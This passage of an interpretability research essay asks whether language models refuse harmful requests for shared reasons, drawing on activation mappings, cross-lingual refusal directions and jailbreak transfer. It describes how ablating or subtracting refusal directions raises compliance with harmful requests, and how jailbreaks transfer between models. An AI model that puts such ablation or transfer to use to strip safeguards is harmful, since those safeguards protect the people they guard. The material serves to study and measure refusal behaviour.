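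To test a mapping, they checked whether a predicted activation was closest to the real activation for the same prompt. With 300 test prompts, guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The new method succeeded 81% to 85% of the time, depending on whether the mapping went to a larger, smaller or similar model. When layers were matched by relative depth instead and the rest of the method stayed the same, the success rate was 69% to 76%.

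They also used these mappings to apply one model's tools to another. A classifier trained to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in one model scored a modest 0.66 to 0.69 on another model's mapped activations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did the same with a direction that makes a model less likely to refuse. On all three sets of harmful requests, the direction had more effect through their mapping than through any of the alternatives.

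This is better evidence than the image experiments that the models share refusal mechanisms. But the mapping uses activations only from the last token of the prompt, after the model has combined all the words, so it isn't evidence about individual words. A good mapping shows that one model's activations contain enough information to predict the other's. But two models can both represent "kill" and "Python" accurately, and so map easily onto each other, even if "kill" raises refusal in one and barely affects it in the other.

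### When similar directions have different effects

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested whether geometric similarity predicts behaviour. The study computed a separate refusal direction from prompts in each language, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

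Ivanova then removed each language's direction from the model's activations and measured compliance again in every language. Because the model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, the effect has to be measured against the refusals that were left:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

An effect of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, and a negative effect means that refusals increased. These values follow from Ivanova's compliance rates:

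| Direction from | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The angles between the directions partly predicted how well they worked across languages. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, and each worked well on the other language. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one and had no real effect on English requests.

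In other cases, the similarity between two directions didn't predict their effects on refusals. The Tajik direction was also nearly perpendicular to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, but removing it eliminated 30% of the refusals in English and 63% in Belarusian. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusals in any language, which seems too strong for Tajik. The English and Belarusian directions were similar, but the English one had a far larger effect on refusals of Bashkir requests. The results for Bashkir and Tajik requests are less certain than the others because few refusals remained in those languages.

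Part of the explanation may be the choice of layer, since a comparison at one layer can miss a similarity at another. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at layers 35 to 40, but the main comparison used layer 30.

These results come from a single model that handles some languages better than others, so they may not carry over to pairs of models. But comparing a model with itself should be an easy case. If the similarity of two directions doesn't reliably predict their effects within one model, it is unlikely to do so between a small open model and a large closed one.

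### Shared weaknesses and shared refusals

Attack transfer looks like more direct evidence because it concerns behaviour. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measured transfer across 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones.

The similarity score is based on neighbour overlap on 10,000 harmless prompts, so it doesn't depend on how the models represent dangerous requests. Both the similarity score and the transfer score are the same in either direction, which leaves 190 distinct pairs of models. Models from one family tend to share training data and safety training, and either could make them similar and give them the same weaknesses.

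The dissimilar pairs with strong transfer are more informative here because they show that two models can share a weakness without having very similar internals. An input that defeats both models might also weaken refusal in general, regardless of which words normally trigger it.

Agreement on refusals has a different problem. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to separate prompts meant to cause refusals from harmless ones. They then ranked new prompts using the classifier's output as a refusal score. The rank correlations between models were often near 0.9.

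A correlation that high is easier to reach than it sounds, for the same reason that prediction fidelity looked high on mixed BoolQ questions. If half the prompts are harmful and every model scores all of them above the harmless ones, the rank correlation will be about 0.75 even when the models order the prompts within each half at random. A correlation of only about 0.6 within each half is enough to raise the overall figure to 0.9. The classifiers also learned from the same labels, which makes their scores more similar.

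More importantly, Chen and colleagues' correlations use one score per prompt, so they don't show whether the models respond to the same tokens. In the Python example, the small and mid-sized models were equally likely to refuse, but because of different words.

### Two models with opposite reasons

A small invented example shows how far the inference can fail. Two models read the same three-word prompt, and each refuses if the weights of the words add up to more than 2:

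| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Refuse |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Refuse |
| A, every weight halved | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Answer |
| B, every weight halved | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Answer |
| A, word 1 deleted | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answer |
| B, word 1 deleted | – | 1 | 3 | 4 | Refuse |

The models rank the words in opposite orders. Halving every weight makes both answer, so an intervention that weakens refusal evenly would appear to transfer perfectly. But deleting the first word changes only model A's decision.

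Their internals can even be identical. Let each model represent a prompt as a list h that records which words are present, so the full prompt is (1, 1, 1). The models differ only in the weights w they apply to it:

refuse if w · h > 2, with w = (3, 1, 0) in model A and w = (0, 1, 3) in model B

Since h is the same in both models, their neighbour overlap is 1 on any set of prompts, and the mapping between them is just the identity. A refusal direction is usually computed as the average difference in h between prompts that cause refusals and prompts that don't. If every prompt in the first group contains all three words and no prompt in the second contains any of them, the direction is (1, 1, 1) in both models. Subtracting half of it from h lowers both totals from 4 to 2, and both models answer. Every kind of indirect evidence discussed here would suggest that the models refuse for the same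 reasons.

The models also make the same decision on every prompt in that test set. But they agree on only four of the eight combinations of the three words, because model A refuses whenever the first word is present and model B refuses whenever the third is.

Real models are unlikely to be this different. The word tables that Zhang and colleagues built for eight models all correlated positively, some strongly. The example shows only that we can't infer how alike two models' reasons are from similar internals and shared weaknesses. Suppose a borrowed direction works in 95% of model pairs that share reasons and in 80% of pairs that don't. Seeing it work would raise the probability of shared reasons from 50% to only 54%.

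### Observations that would separate reasons from outcomes

The most useful tests change one word of a prompt at a time. A researcher can take prompts that both models refuse, replace each word in turn, and record which replacements make each model answer. If the same replacements work in both, that is good evidence of shared reasons. Models A and B would fail this test because the same replacements would not work in both.

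Researchers could use learned mappings to test whether individual words affect both models in similar ways. They would delete a word from the surrogate's prompt, pass the resulting change in activations through the mapping, and predict how far the target's activations should move along the target's own refusal direction. They would then delete the same word from the target's prompt and compare the actual movement with the prediction. If the predictions are accurate for words left out of the mapping's training, the two models share more than a general tendency to refuse. Outsiders could run this test only on open models.

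Any such test also needs a baseline that picks the most obviously alarming word. People could choose these words before seeing either model's scores. Without this baseline, a surrogate that picks "strangle" in the request about Christmas lights would get too much credit, because anyone could have picked that word. Poppi and colleagues' category names are a similar control for directions, and they produced much of the effect on two of the four generators.

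Suppose a surrogate and the baseline each try to name the target's most influential word in 100 over-refused prompts:

| | Prompts | Surrogate correct | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pick the same word | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| They pick different words | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| All prompts | 100 | 74 | 70 |

The surrogate's 74% includes prompts where the picks agree, but only the 20 where they differ can show what the surrogate adds. The surrogate does better on nine of those and worse on five, and 14 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. A convincing test would need far more prompts where the picks differ, so it makes sense to look for them deliberately.

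The same idea works for whole sets of scores. Have people rate how alarming each word is, and then calculate how well the surrogate's scores match the target's once those ratings are taken into account:

r(S,T given R) = [ r(S,T) − r(S,R) · r(T,R) ] / √[ (1 − r(S,R)²)(1 − r(T,R)²) ]

If the surrogate's and target's scores correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with the ratings at 0.7, the correlation between the two sets of scores falls to about 0.22 after controlling for the ratings.

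A surrogate that doesn't beat the baseline may still share the target's reasons, since both models may be reacting to alarming words. But then a list of alarming words would work as well, with almost no computation. A surrogate is more likely to be useful on words that don't look alarming, such as "Python" in the request about killing a process. That word can keep a model from refusing, and a list of alarming words wouldn't include it.
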